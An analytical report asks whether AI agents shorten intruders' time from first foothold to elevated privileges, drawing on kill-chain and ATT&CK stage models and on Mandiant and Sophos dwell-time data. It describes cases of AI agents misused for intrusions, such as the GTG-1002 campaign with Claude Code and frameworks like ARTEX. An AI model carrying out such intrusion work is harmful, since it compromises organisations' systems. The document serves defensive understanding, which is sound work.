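# Do AI agents shorten the time from first foothold to elevated privileges? What attack-stage models and incident data show

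## What is being asked about AI agents and the speed of intrusions?

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers and whatever the intruder then does inside, such as copying files, spying on staff, or locking machines and demanding a ransom. The intruder usually starts on an ordinary computer with an ordinary user's rights, and the things worth stealing are elsewhere. Intruders therefore usually work through several stages, and Lockheed Martin and MITRE each publish a widely used model of them. Security firms that investigate afterwards use logs to work out how long some of those stages took.

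Since 2025 some intruders have handed part of this work to AI agents, and governments and security firms now say this has made intrusions faster. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that attackers have used agents to increase the speed and scale of intrusions relative to traditional campaigns. By November 2026 CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but the alert gives no timings.

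The question here is only whether an intruder with an AI agent gets from the first foothold to elevated privileges sooner than an intruder without one. Defenders care about that interval because an intrusion is easier to stop during it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm, advises defenders to act while the intruder still holds a single system, because recovering later is much harder.

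### One intrusion, timed

In an invented example, an intruder gets into the receptionist's machine at an accounting office with forty computers at 09:00 on a Monday. This is the foothold, the first working access inside the network. The intruder can read the receptionist's files but cannot open the payroll server or change anyone else's settings. At 15:00 the intruder obtains the rights of a network administrator, which is called privilege escalation. At 16:00 the intruder uses those rights to enter the payroll server. This is lateral movement, the move from the first compromised system to another. Nobody notices the intrusion until 09:00 on the Monday two weeks later, when a technician asks about a login that no one can explain.

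An investigator could time this intrusion in at least three ways. The foothold-to-privilege time, from the first foothold to administrator rights, was six hours. Breakout time, which the security company CrowdStrike (2026) publishes, is the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system, and here it was seven hours. Dwell time, as Google Cloud defines it in a summary of Mandiant's data, is the period from compromise to detection. In practice, investigators have to count it from the first evidence of compromise they can find. In the accounting office, it was 14 days.

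Now suppose the intruder is much quicker and has administrator rights by 09:10. The remaining work still takes an hour, so the intruder moves to the payroll server at 10:10. The technician asks the same question on the same Monday.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | First version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold-to-privilege time | First foothold | First elevated privileges | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
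| Breakout time | Initial access | First move to another system | 7 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Dwell time | First evidence of compromise | Detection | 14 days | 14 days |

Dwell time has not moved, and simple arithmetic explains why. Whenever the intruder gains privileges before anyone notices,

dwell time = foothold-to-privilege time + time from privileges to detection.

In the first version, the intruder takes 6 hours to gain administrator rights and then holds them for 13 days and 18 hours. In the faster one, the intruder takes 10 minutes and holds them for 13 days, 23 hours and 50 minutes. The time saved at the start becomes extra time with administrator rights. Six hours is also less than 2% of fourteen days, so the speed-up affects only a very small part of the dwell time.

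The common phrase "dwell time between foothold and privilege escalation" therefore mixes two measures. Both start at the foothold, but dwell time ends when the defender detects the intrusion, while the other interval ends when the intruder gains elevated privileges. A shorter dwell time is normally good news for defenders and a shorter time to elevated privileges is bad news, so someone who confuses the two could interpret the same number either way. Google Cloud, for example, welcomed the fall in global median dwell time from 16 days in 2022 to 10 days in 2023 as a win for defenders, although ransomware contributed to the fall.

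Real data show that dwell time does not always fall when intruders get faster. Mandiant also reports a hand-off time, the time between one group's initial access and the transfer of that access to a second group. The median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Over the last year of that period, median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14. The two changes partly reflect different intruders, since criminal gangs drove the fall in hand-off time and long espionage operations drove much of the rise in dwell time. But a reader who had only the dwell times would have concluded that intrusions were slowing down.

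Dwell time falls only if intrusions are detected sooner, which may well happen with agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers agent-run attacks noisy and so easy to detect, but warns that later tools may put more emphasis on stealth. If a noisy agent got into the accounting office at 09:00 on the first Monday, it might set off an alarm at 11:00. The dwell time would be only two hours, a good result by that measure, even if the intruder had been an administrator since 09:10.

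Breakout time is more closely related to the time from first foothold to elevated privileges, but it is not a safe substitute either. In the example, the intruder needed administrator rights before moving to a second machine. Another intruder might move first, with the receptionist's own rights, and become an administrator on the second machine hours later. Breakout time would then be shorter than the time to elevated privileges.

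### Agents, assistants and people at keyboards

An AI agent here means a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, with little human input between steps. Unlike older automation, it can look at the result of each step and try something else. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next) follow the same steps everywhere, so one patch can stop all of them at once.

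This distinction matters for timing because scripts are fast too. A script may finish in seconds if it fits its target, but when it doesn't, it fails and a person has to work out why. If agents save time, much of the saving presumably comes from handling such failures without waiting for a person.

CISA uses the term "agentic offensive framework" for software that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. The best known is currently ARTEX. According to the NCSC, such software was originally designed for red teaming, which means attacking an organisation with its permission to test its defences. CISA states that the frameworks don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target, so the official claim is about speed and scale.

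Intruders use AI to very different degrees, so this report sorts cases into three rough grades. These grades are not an industry standard.

In a human-driven intrusion, a person works without help from AI. The accounting-office intruder reads each result, decides what to do next and types the commands, so that intrusion is human-driven even if the intruder uses ready-made scripts.

In an AI-assisted intrusion, a person still carries out the attack, with help from AI. In 2025, Mandiant often saw attackers become more productive by using language models to research targets, write malware or compose messages to trick staff.

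In an agent-driven intrusion, an AI agent chooses and takes most of the steps. The standard example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against around thirty organisations. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work.

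Google's threat analysts distinguish the last two grades in much the same way. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) summarises their account: attackers are moving beyond using AI to write code or research targets, and are building systems that run parts of an attack and handle failures with limited human intervention. Google Cloud's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes this as a shift from basic prompting to agentic workflows.

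Some cases are hard to classify. Mandiant investigated a password-stealing program that looked for AI tools already on the victim's machine and used them to run prompts the criminals had written in advance. The attack used a language model inside the network but followed a fixed plan, so it looks more like a script that calls a model than like an agent.

The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the work, not of the time. An agent might do nine-tenths of the steps in a few minutes and then wait overnight for a person to approve the next one, so an intrusion could count as agent-driven and still be slow.

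### The claim to be tested

Stated exactly, the claim is this: for comparable intruders and comparable targets, using an AI agent lowers the foothold-to-privilege time.

"Comparable intruders" means people of similar skill with similar aims. If the most capable groups are also the first to adopt agents, their intrusions will be quick for reasons that have little to do with the agents. "Comparable targets" means similar defences and a similar starting position. An intruder who begins with an administrator's stolen password has a foothold-to-privilege time of zero, with or without AI, so many such cases in one group would distort the comparison. Intruders without agents include both the human-driven and the AI-assisted kind. Which kind a study used matters, because an agent could be much faster than a person working alone but only slightly faster than a person with a good chatbot.

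Most of the public statements concern the speed of a whole attack rather than the step from first foothold to elevated privileges. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a case described by Unit 42, the research and response team at Palo Alto Networks, in which agents helped an attacker breach a company network in under 10 hours. The article compares this with weeks of intrusion work. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar case from the response firm Sygnia, in which a lone attacker using agentic AI took 72 hours to carry out an attack that would otherwise have taken weeks. The time from foothold to elevated privileges is an unknown part of each figure.

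The estimated speedup also depends heavily on the human baseline, which nobody measured in the case itself. Mandiant's human red teams needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, according to the 2023 summary. Ten hours is about 34 times faster than two weeks of human work, but 12 to 17 times faster than the red teams. Sygnia's 72 hours is only about twice as fast as the red teams. The red teams had different targets and goals, so none of these ratios is very reliable.

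Microsoft's version is closer to the claim. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports the company's warning that AI has given attackers the advantage over defenders in speed and scale. "Post-compromise" correctly puts the start at the first foothold, but the end point is unclear. It could be gaining administrator rights, reaching a second machine or stealing data.

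Speed and scale are often mentioned together, but an attacker can increase scale without increasing speed. Suppose an operator's agents break into thirty offices at once, and each intrusion takes the same six hours as the one above. By 15:00 the operator has administrator rights in thirty networks, an average of one every twelve minutes. That would be a serious problem for the thirty offices taken together, but the time from foothold to elevated privileges has not changed, and each office has as long to react as before.

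### What would count for it, and what against

The clearest evidence that agents shorten the time from foothold to elevated privileges would come from an experiment. Researchers would give attackers of similar skill the same foothold in a cyber range (an isolated practice network), let half of them use agents, and record how long each took to gain elevated privileges. Consistently shorter times in the agent group would support the claim, at least for networks like the one tested. Incident records could also support it if investigators had timed both steps in many real cases, knew which intruders had used agents, and still found shorter times with agents after matching cases by intruder skill and target. Comparing one attacker group's times before and after it adopted agents would also be informative, although other things tend to change over the same period.

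Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding from April 2026 that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion from start to finish on a small, weakly defended network. This shows that the models can carry out such an intrusion, but judging whether they gain elevated privileges faster than people do would also require the time at which each model gained them and a human time on the same network.

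It would count against the claim if a matched comparison found no difference or found the agents slower, if a gap disappeared once researchers compared like with like, or if intruders without agents had sped up just as much over the same years. The last is a real possibility. CrowdStrike puts the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, a 65% increase in speed on 2024. When CrowdStrike (2026) announced its yearly threat report, its head of counter adversary operations, Adam Meyers, credited AI with "compressing the time between intent and execution". But in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that the firm does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and he attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. He also explains the 22-second hand-off without AI, saying that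 the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in.

Both firms could be right, since AI might speed up intrusions that would have succeeded anyway. But a trend cannot separate the effect of agents from that of better teamwork among criminals, and Meyers does not compare intruders who used AI with those who did not.

A fair test has to report how many intruders gained elevated privileges as well as how quickly they did it. Suppose ten people attack ten similar offices, and eight of them gain administrator rights, typically after six hours. Ten AI agents attack ten more offices; three gain administrator rights within ten minutes, and the other seven get stuck on the first machine. Among the successful attacks, the agents look at least 36 times faster. But an office would probably be safer facing the agents, because seven of their ten attacks fail, compared with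 two of the ten by people.

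## How do the Lockheed Martin and MITRE models divide an intrusion into stages?

To compare intruders who use agents with those who don't, investigators have to measure the time between the same two events in every case. They can look for those events in the stage models, though Lockheed Martin and MITRE designed these to help defenders stop or describe intrusions, not to time them. The models also differ most in how they treat the period just after the intruder gets in, which is the period this report examines.

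### The kill chain

The best-known model comes from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the idea from American military doctrine, where a kill chain is the process of finding a target, fixing its location, tracking it, choosing a weapon, striking and assessing the result. It is a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In their version the intruder has to complete the chain, in seven phases:

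1. **Reconnaissance.** The intruder chooses a target and researches it, for example by collecting staff email addresses.
2. **Weaponization.** The intruder packs a remote-control program together with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. **Delivery.** The package reaches the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB devices.
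4. **Exploitation.** The intruder's code runs on the victim's machine, either because of a flaw or because someone fell for a trick.
5. **Installation.** A backdoor goes onto the machine, so that the intruder can stay.
6. **Command and control.** The machine connects to a server that the intruder runs, which gives the intruder "hands on the keyboard" access.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The intruder does what they came to do, typically copying data out. Moving on to other machines also belongs here.

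For each phase, the paper lists ways a defender could detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy an attack. In the exploitation phase, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect the attack, a patch can deny it, and a memory protection can disrupt it after it starts. For the seventh phase, the paper lists an audit log to detect the intruder, traffic controls to slow the theft and a honeypot (a decoy system) to deceive the intruder, but no way to deny or disrupt the attack.

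The paper's central argument is that a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of its seven phases, because the attacker must get through all of them. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, explains that this reversed the common view that an attacker has to be lucky only once while the defender has to be right every time.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's defences have a 30% chance of stopping an intruder at each phase, independently of the others. The intruder gets through all seven phases with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%. But the intruders Hutchins and colleagues had in mind try repeatedly, and with twelve attempts at the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Defences at each phase are therefore not enough, and much of the paper argues that defenders should also study every failed attempt, because intruders reuse tools and infrastructure that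 defenders can recognise next time.

Their evidence is a case from March 2009. Lockheed Martin received malicious emails on March 3, 4 and 23. The March 23 email had a new sender, new recipients and an exploit for a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the intruders reused the same backdoor and one of the same internet addresses, and the defenders blocked the attempt. None of the three attempts reached the seventh phase.

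This example illustrates the argument well, but it is a single success that the defenders chose from their own files. It also involves learning between attempts over days and weeks, and the argument may not hold for much faster attacks.

The kill chain has no phase for privilege escalation. An intruder who becomes an administrator is in phase seven both before and after. This follows from the paper's purpose, which was to move defenders' attention to the phases before a compromise. Hutchins and colleagues criticise an early Mandiant model for being based on what happens afterwards. MITRE (2012) puts the main division in its own kill chain in much the same place, at the exploit, after which defenders are responding to an incident rather than acting before the adversary has a foothold.

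### ATT&CK

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, started instead with what intruders do after they break in. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace the ATT&CK catalogue to exercises on part of MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a common vocabulary for intruders' actions. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems.

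A tactic is a goal, the reason for an action. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of the technique. Credential Access, for instance, is a tactic, and copying stored passwords out of an operating system is one technique for it. MITRE currently lists these tactics:

| Tactic | What the intruder is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for later operations |
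| Resource Development | Obtain resources to support the operation |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, and look like normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
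| Discovery | Work out what the environment contains |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Steal data |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

Older studies count 14, because Stealth and Defense Impairment were a single tactic, Defense Evasion, until MITRE split it in April 2026.

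According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics in the table are unordered, and a single intrusion may not include all of them, because an intruder's goals change along the way. An intruder may explore the network, steal a password, explore again with the new rights, and only then set up a way to stay. One action can also fall under several tactics. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* notes that techniques for gaining rights often overlap with techniques for persistence. For example, an intruder who makes a program start with the computer and run with the system's own rights gains both higher privileges and a way to stay.

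So ATT&CK names the event that should end the measurement, but it doesn't record how long an intruder takes to reach it. Strom and colleagues list the information that each entry held in 2020. For a privilege-escalation technique, this included the lowest permissions an intruder needs to use it and the permissions the intruder ends up with. The list has no item for how long the step takes or what came before it, so those details have to come from the logs of the individual case.

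This gap matters more when an AI agent carries out the intrusion. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity into ATT&CK's categories. All 13,873 observations fitted a category, but the version of ATT&CK they used had no entries for an AI system that links stages together by itself or decides mid-attack where to go next. They argue that this behaviour determines the speed and scale of the most dangerous operations. GTG-1002, the group behind the Claude Code espionage campaign, got the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts had more than 30. Anthropic assigned these scores itself, partly based on how much the AI contributed, so the ranking is not independent evidence. Still, two intrusions can produce the same list of techniques when one took ten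 minutes and the other ten days.

MITRE's October release added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. These additions should make it easier to record that an intruder used AI, but they still don't show how long the intruder took to get from first foothold to elevated privileges.

### Mandiant's lifecycle and the Unified Kill Chain

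Mandiant's *Targeted attack life cycle* gives far more detail about what happens after the break-in. Its eight stages are initial reconnaissance, initial compromise, establish foothold, escalate privileges, internal reconnaissance, move laterally, maintain presence and complete mission. In the initial compromise, the attacker runs malicious code on a company system. Immediately afterwards, the attacker establishes a foothold by securing continued control, typically with a backdoor. The attacker then escalates privileges, often with stolen passwords.

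The foothold and the elevated privileges are therefore neighbouring stages, and the time between them is nearly the interval this report examines. Mandiant doesn't present the stages as a rigid order. Aldridge (2012), who described the same lifecycle in a Black Hat conference paper, cautioned that not all targeted attacks follow it exactly.

Pols designed the Unified Kill Chain to combine the detail of ATT&CK with the order of the kill chain. The model comes from *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, an executive master's thesis at Leiden University; Fancy Bear is a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft dates the model to 2017 and counts 18 stages in three groups: getting an initial foothold, spreading through the network and acting on the objectives. Privilege escalation is a single stage in the middle group. The foothold is the result of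 the whole first group, so an analyst measuring the time from foothold to elevated privileges has to decide which of several events to count as the start.

### One intrusion in four models

The table below shows how each model labels the steps of the earlier accounting-office intrusion, with a few steps filled in. Some rows could have other ATT&CK labels, depending on how the intruder carried out the step.

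| Time | What happens | Kill chain | ATT&CK | Mandiant's lifecycle | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week before | The intruder researches the staff and prepares an attachment | Reconnaissance, weaponization | Reconnaissance, Resource Development | Initial reconnaissance | Reconnaissance, weaponization |
| Monday 09:00 | The receptionist opens the attachment and the intruder's code runs | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution | Initial compromise | Delivery, exploitation |
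| 09:05 | A backdoor is in place and connects to the intruder | Installation, command and control | Persistence, Command and Control | Establish foothold | Persistence, command and control |
| 11:00 | The intruder looks round the network | Actions on objectives | Discovery | Internal reconnaissance | Discovery |
| 15:00 | The intruder gains administrator rights | Actions on objectives | Privilege Escalation | Escalate privileges | Privilege escalation |
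| 16:00 | The intruder enters the payroll server | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement | Move laterally | Lateral movement |
| 17:00 | The intruder copies the payroll records out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | Complete mission | Exfiltration |

In the kill chain column, everything from 11:00 onwards has the same label. An analyst who recorded only the start of each phase could not tell if an agent had gained administrator rights at 09:10 instead of 15:00. The other three columns have a boundary at 15:00.

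Even Mandiant's lifecycle needs two more rules before it can be used to measure time, and the first is which event counts as the start. The intruder's code ran at 09:00, but by Mandiant's definition the foothold came with the backdoor at 09:05. That five-minute difference hardly matters for the intruder who needed six hours, but for one who had administrator rights by 09:10, it halves the measured time from ten minutes to five. Using the same starting event therefore matters more when comparing faster intrusions.

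The other rule defines which privileges count as elevated. MITRE's definition includes full control of a system, administrator rights on one machine, a user account with similar powers, and an account with access to a specific system or function. Suppose the intruder had become administrator of the receptionist's computer at 11:00 and of the whole network at 15:00. The time from foothold to elevated privileges would be either two hours or six, and both figures would fit the definition. A study that timed agents to the first point and people to the second would find agents three times faster even if both took the same time to reach each point.

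A stage model can include both escalation and time. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* describes a scheme by McQueen and colleagues with five stages, one of them escalation, which used the expected time to compromise to find the weakest links along an attacker's path. Those times are planning estimates of how long a step should take, so they can't replace timestamps from real intrusions.

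The choice of model may also affect what data security teams record. Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, examines the kill chain as a framework that shapes how security teams work and how they describe threats. If so, a team trained on seven phases might well record when the malware arrived and when the data left, but not when the intruder became an administrator.

### Is the kill chain too linear, and too concerned with malware?

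Critics have complained for years that real intruders don't go through the Lockheed Martin model's seven phases in order. Microsoft says attackers have changed their tactics and don't always follow every stage, which is one reason the industry turned to models such as MITRE's ATT&CK.

Supporters of the kill chain can answer that the order of the stages was never the important part. The CyberWire says the paper's great insight is that every intruder, whether spy, criminal or activist, has to complete a set of tasks, so a defender can put controls at every stage. MITRE calls the two models complementary, with ATT&CK describing behaviour at a lower level and the kill chain giving the high-level objectives in order.

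This reply holds for intruders who take the steps in a strange order or repeat some of them, but it holds less well for intruders who skip steps. The argument about one broken link assumes that every link is necessary. If intruders can do without a phase, blocking it won't stop them. Likewise, an intruder with two routes to the payroll server can lose one and use the other. The objection that matters is therefore that intruders may have alternatives, which the word "linear" rather obscures.

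The second complaint is that the model focuses on malware crossing a boundary. Malone (2016) quotes two versions in *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*. Giora Engel wrote that the kill chain reinforces "old-school, perimeter-focused, malware-prevention thinking". Patrick Reidy, in a 2013 talk on insider threats at the FBI, found the model excellent for external attacks but a poor fit for insiders, who already have access.

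The wording of the phases supports Engel. Weaponization by definition involves a remote-control program, and so does installation unless the intruder uses another backdoor. An early trend report from Mandiant had also described advanced attackers who used malware to gain the first foothold and then switched to legitimate passwords to move around and take data. Anyone looking only for malware would lose track of such an intruder at about the start of the interval from foothold to elevated privileges.

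Hutchins and colleagues have a partial answer. Their exploitation phase can involve tricking a user instead of attacking software, and their last phase allows for an intruder who wants the first machine only to reach others. They concentrated on the early phases because defenders who study only what happens after a compromise have fewer clues, and an intruder can evade them by changing the backdoor. This is a reasonable argument for stopping intruders early, but it doesn't help describe the ones who get through. Malone's solution was to expand the chain while keeping its basic idea.

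The complaint about the perimeter is the more serious of the two for measuring timing. Investigators can use timestamps to put steps in the right order whatever the model, but they can't use them to find a boundary between stages that nobody has defined.

### Stolen accounts and cloud services

Now suppose a stranger buys the bookkeeper's password from another criminal and logs in to the office's online payroll service. Nobody sends an attachment, no malicious code runs on the forty computers, and none of them connects to an intruder's server.

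The kill chain describes this badly, because the intruder went from perhaps some reconnaissance to acting on objectives, with little or nothing in the five phases between. The argument that defenders need to break only one link also gets weaker. With the same invented 30% chance of stopping the intruder at each phase, going from seven phases to two raises the intruder's chance of getting through from about 8% to 49%.

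Mandiant's lifecycle partly fits this intrusion. Mandiant defines initial compromise by malicious code, so on a strict reading that stage never happened. The later stages make sense without malware, and Mandiant includes stolen passwords under escalation and use of the company's own remote-access service under maintaining presence. An analyst could reasonably treat the first login as the foothold, but this adapts the model, and other analysts might adapt it differently.

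ATT&CK fits best because it covers cloud infrastructure, online software and identity providers (services that handle logins for many systems), and MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) covers this kind of access. One of its examples shows why such intrusions are hard to time. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity system, the hacking group Sandworm used valid accounts to escalate privileges, move laterally and establish persistence. If a single login served all three purposes, there would be no interval to measure.

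The login may not stand out in the records either. Strom and colleagues point out that people in any organisation use valid accounts all the time, so account use rarely justifies an alert without further context. An investigator may therefore know exactly when a login happened but not whether an employee or the intruder made it.

Whether the intruder gained elevated privileges depends on the definition. The bookkeeper is not an administrator, but the account can see everyone's salary and perhaps change where the money goes. MITRE's broad definition includes accounts with access to a specific system or function, so under it the intruder arguably had elevated access from the first login, and the time from foothold to elevated privileges is zero. If only administrator rights count, the intruder never gained them and there is no time to measure, even though the intruder may have redirected the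 whole month's pay.

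## How long do intruders stay before they are noticed?

Dwell time avoids most of these boundary problems because an investigator needs only two dates to calculate it: the date of the first evidence of the intruder and the date somebody noticed. The investigator doesn't need to know which stage the intruder had reached or what rights they had. That is probably one reason the public record of dwell times is so long, with Mandiant's figures going back to 2011.

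### How Mandiant counts

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher reports dwell time as a median number of days, so a few intrusions that last for years hardly affect the figure.

An organisation may find an intruder itself, be told by an outside body such as the police or a security company, or hear from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. The intruder's stay is measured up to the arrival of a ransom note, even though the victim has not really detected anything.

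The cases are Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks, which took more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025. An undiscovered intrusion has no dwell time yet, so it isn't in the data. The reporting period has also changed. The 2017 figure covers October 2016 to September 2017, the 2021 figure covers the fifteen months from October 2020 to December 2021, and recent figures cover calendar years.

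| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Found by the victim (days) | Victim told from outside (days) | Share found by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
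| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The median dwell time fell by about 98% between 2011 and 2023 and has risen twice since. Mandiant (2025) described the one-day rise in 2024 as the first since M-Trends began, but its series also rose in 2017, from 99 days to 101. The 2017 and 2024 rises are too small to mean much, while the rise to 14 days in 2025 is more interesting.

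### Who noticed, and who the intruder was

In 2025, victims found 52% of the intrusions themselves, after a median of nine days. Outside organizations reported 34%, after a median of 26 days, and attackers announced the remaining 14%, after a median of seven days.

Much of the table's rise in the time before a warning from outside, from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, may come from how Mandiant grouped the cases. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave a 2024 median of 26 days when the warning came from outside bodies, such as police and security companies, and five when it came from the attackers. The table's 11 days therefore looks like a figure for both groups together, while the 25 days for 2025 is close to the 2024 figure for outside bodies alone. If so, outside bodies were about as slow in 2025 as in 2024.

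How long intruders go unnoticed depends more on the type of intruder than on who notices them. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days for espionage cases and the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and earn money for the North Korean government. The median for ransomware was nine days.

The IT workers show that a dwell time may reveal little about the intrusion itself. Their employer gives them an account and access rights, so they don't need to break in. They want to stay unnoticed for as long as they can keep drawing a salary, which in several of Mandiant's cases was more than a year. Such a worker could add a dwell time of four months or more to the data without trying to gain higher privileges.

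### Why the median rose in 2025

Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. Among the groups its investigators encountered, the share engaged in espionage rose from 8% to 16%, while the share motivated by money fell from 55% to 41%.

A change in the mix of intrusions is enough to produce such a rise. In an invented set of nine intrusions with dwell times of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 14, 30, 90 and 122 days, the median is 11 days. Adding two more espionage cases of 122 days each raises it to 14, although no intruder has become slower or better at hiding.

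When he announced the 2026 edition, Kutscher gave a somewhat different explanation, that the rise "likely reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". That would mean intruders had become harder to find, not just that more of them were spies. The detailed figures fit the first explanation better. The share of intrusions that lasted more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%, and all the growth was in intrusions lasting between one week and six months. The median rose from 10 days to 12 in the Americas and from 6 to 15 in Japan and Asia-Pacific, but fell from 27 to 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If intruders in general had become better at hiding, the median would probably have risen there too.

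However, the regional medians are not very firm. The percentages Kutscher gives for Japan and Asia-Pacific are consistent with 51 cases, and with so few, a handful of long espionage intrusions can move the median by days.

### Intrusions that outlast the logs

The longest intrusions in the 2026 edition involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that a suspected Chinese espionage group installs on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. These intrusions lasted a mean of 393 days, which isn't directly comparable to the 14-day median.

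Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days to save money. If one of them discovers a BRICKSTORM intrusion on day 393, its logs begin on day 303, long after the break-in, the first elevated privileges and probably the first move to another machine. Some organisations keep logs for 360 days, but even those would begin on day 33. The most detailed record, the live data from security software on each computer, typically goes back only 7 to 30 days. Kutscher concludes that evidence of how the intruder got in will probably not exist in such cases.

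If the oldest traces of an intrusion are gone, its dwell time also looks shorter than it was. An error of a few weeks matters little in an intrusion of 393 days, but without those traces the time from foothold to elevated privileges can't be measured at all. Some espionage groups make the problem worse by deleting login records and changing the dates on files.

### Why Sophos gets a lower figure

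The British security company Sophos publishes a second series, with much lower medians. Its latest Active Adversary report, *Nowhere, man* (2026), covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 and gives a median dwell time of three days.

Sophos combines two kinds of case. In 31% of them, an organisation called in Sophos's incident responders, and intruders had gone unnoticed for a median of five days. The other 69% came from customers whose networks Sophos already monitored, where the median was two days. This accounts for part of the gap with Mandiant, since intruders should be noticed sooner on a monitored network.

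Monitoring can't fully explain the difference, because even the five days is far below Mandiant's 14. The victims also differ. In Sophos's cases, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half had 250 or fewer. Manufacturers were the largest group, at about 20%. Spies are presumably less interested in a small manufacturer than in the technology companies and banks at the top of Mandiant's list. But Mandiant's ransomware cases, which exclude most spying, still have a median of nine days, so something else must contribute, perhaps the victims' size or how each firm selects its cases.

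The mix of cases in the Sophos series also changed. Its median halved from four days to two in 2024, mainly because Sophos had added the monitored customers to the data, according to Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID’s Top Risks* (2025). The halving therefore doesn't show that defenders became twice as fast in a year. Sophos describes the latest median of three days as both stable and a decrease, although the headline figure a year earlier was two. The median for the cases its incident responders handled did fall, by 29%.

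Missing logs were also among the most common weaknesses that Sophos investigators recorded. Cases where the victim hadn't kept logs long enough doubled in a year, largely because many firewalls keep them for seven days by default and some for only 24 hours.

### What brought dwell time down before 2024

Dwell times are usually said to have fallen because defenders got better at detection and because more of the intruders were ransomware gangs, who announce themselves. Vumetric's *Global attacker median dwell time continues to fall* (2024) gives the first reason, treating shorter dwell times and more victims discovering intrusions themselves as together a sign of better detection worldwide.

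Mandiant's series supports this for 2011 to 2017, when the share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 6% to 62% and the median dwell time fell from 416 days to 101. Over the next five years, that share dropped to 37% but the median still fell to 16 days, so victims finding more of the intrusions themselves can't explain the later decline.

Victims may have found intruders sooner. For intrusions that victims discovered themselves, the median dwell time fell from 57.5 days in 2017 to 13 in 2022. It fell even more steeply, from 186 days to 19, for intrusions they learned of from someone else, but that category includes ransom notes. If a gang encrypts a company's files after a week and demands money, the dwell time is seven days, however poor the company's defences are.

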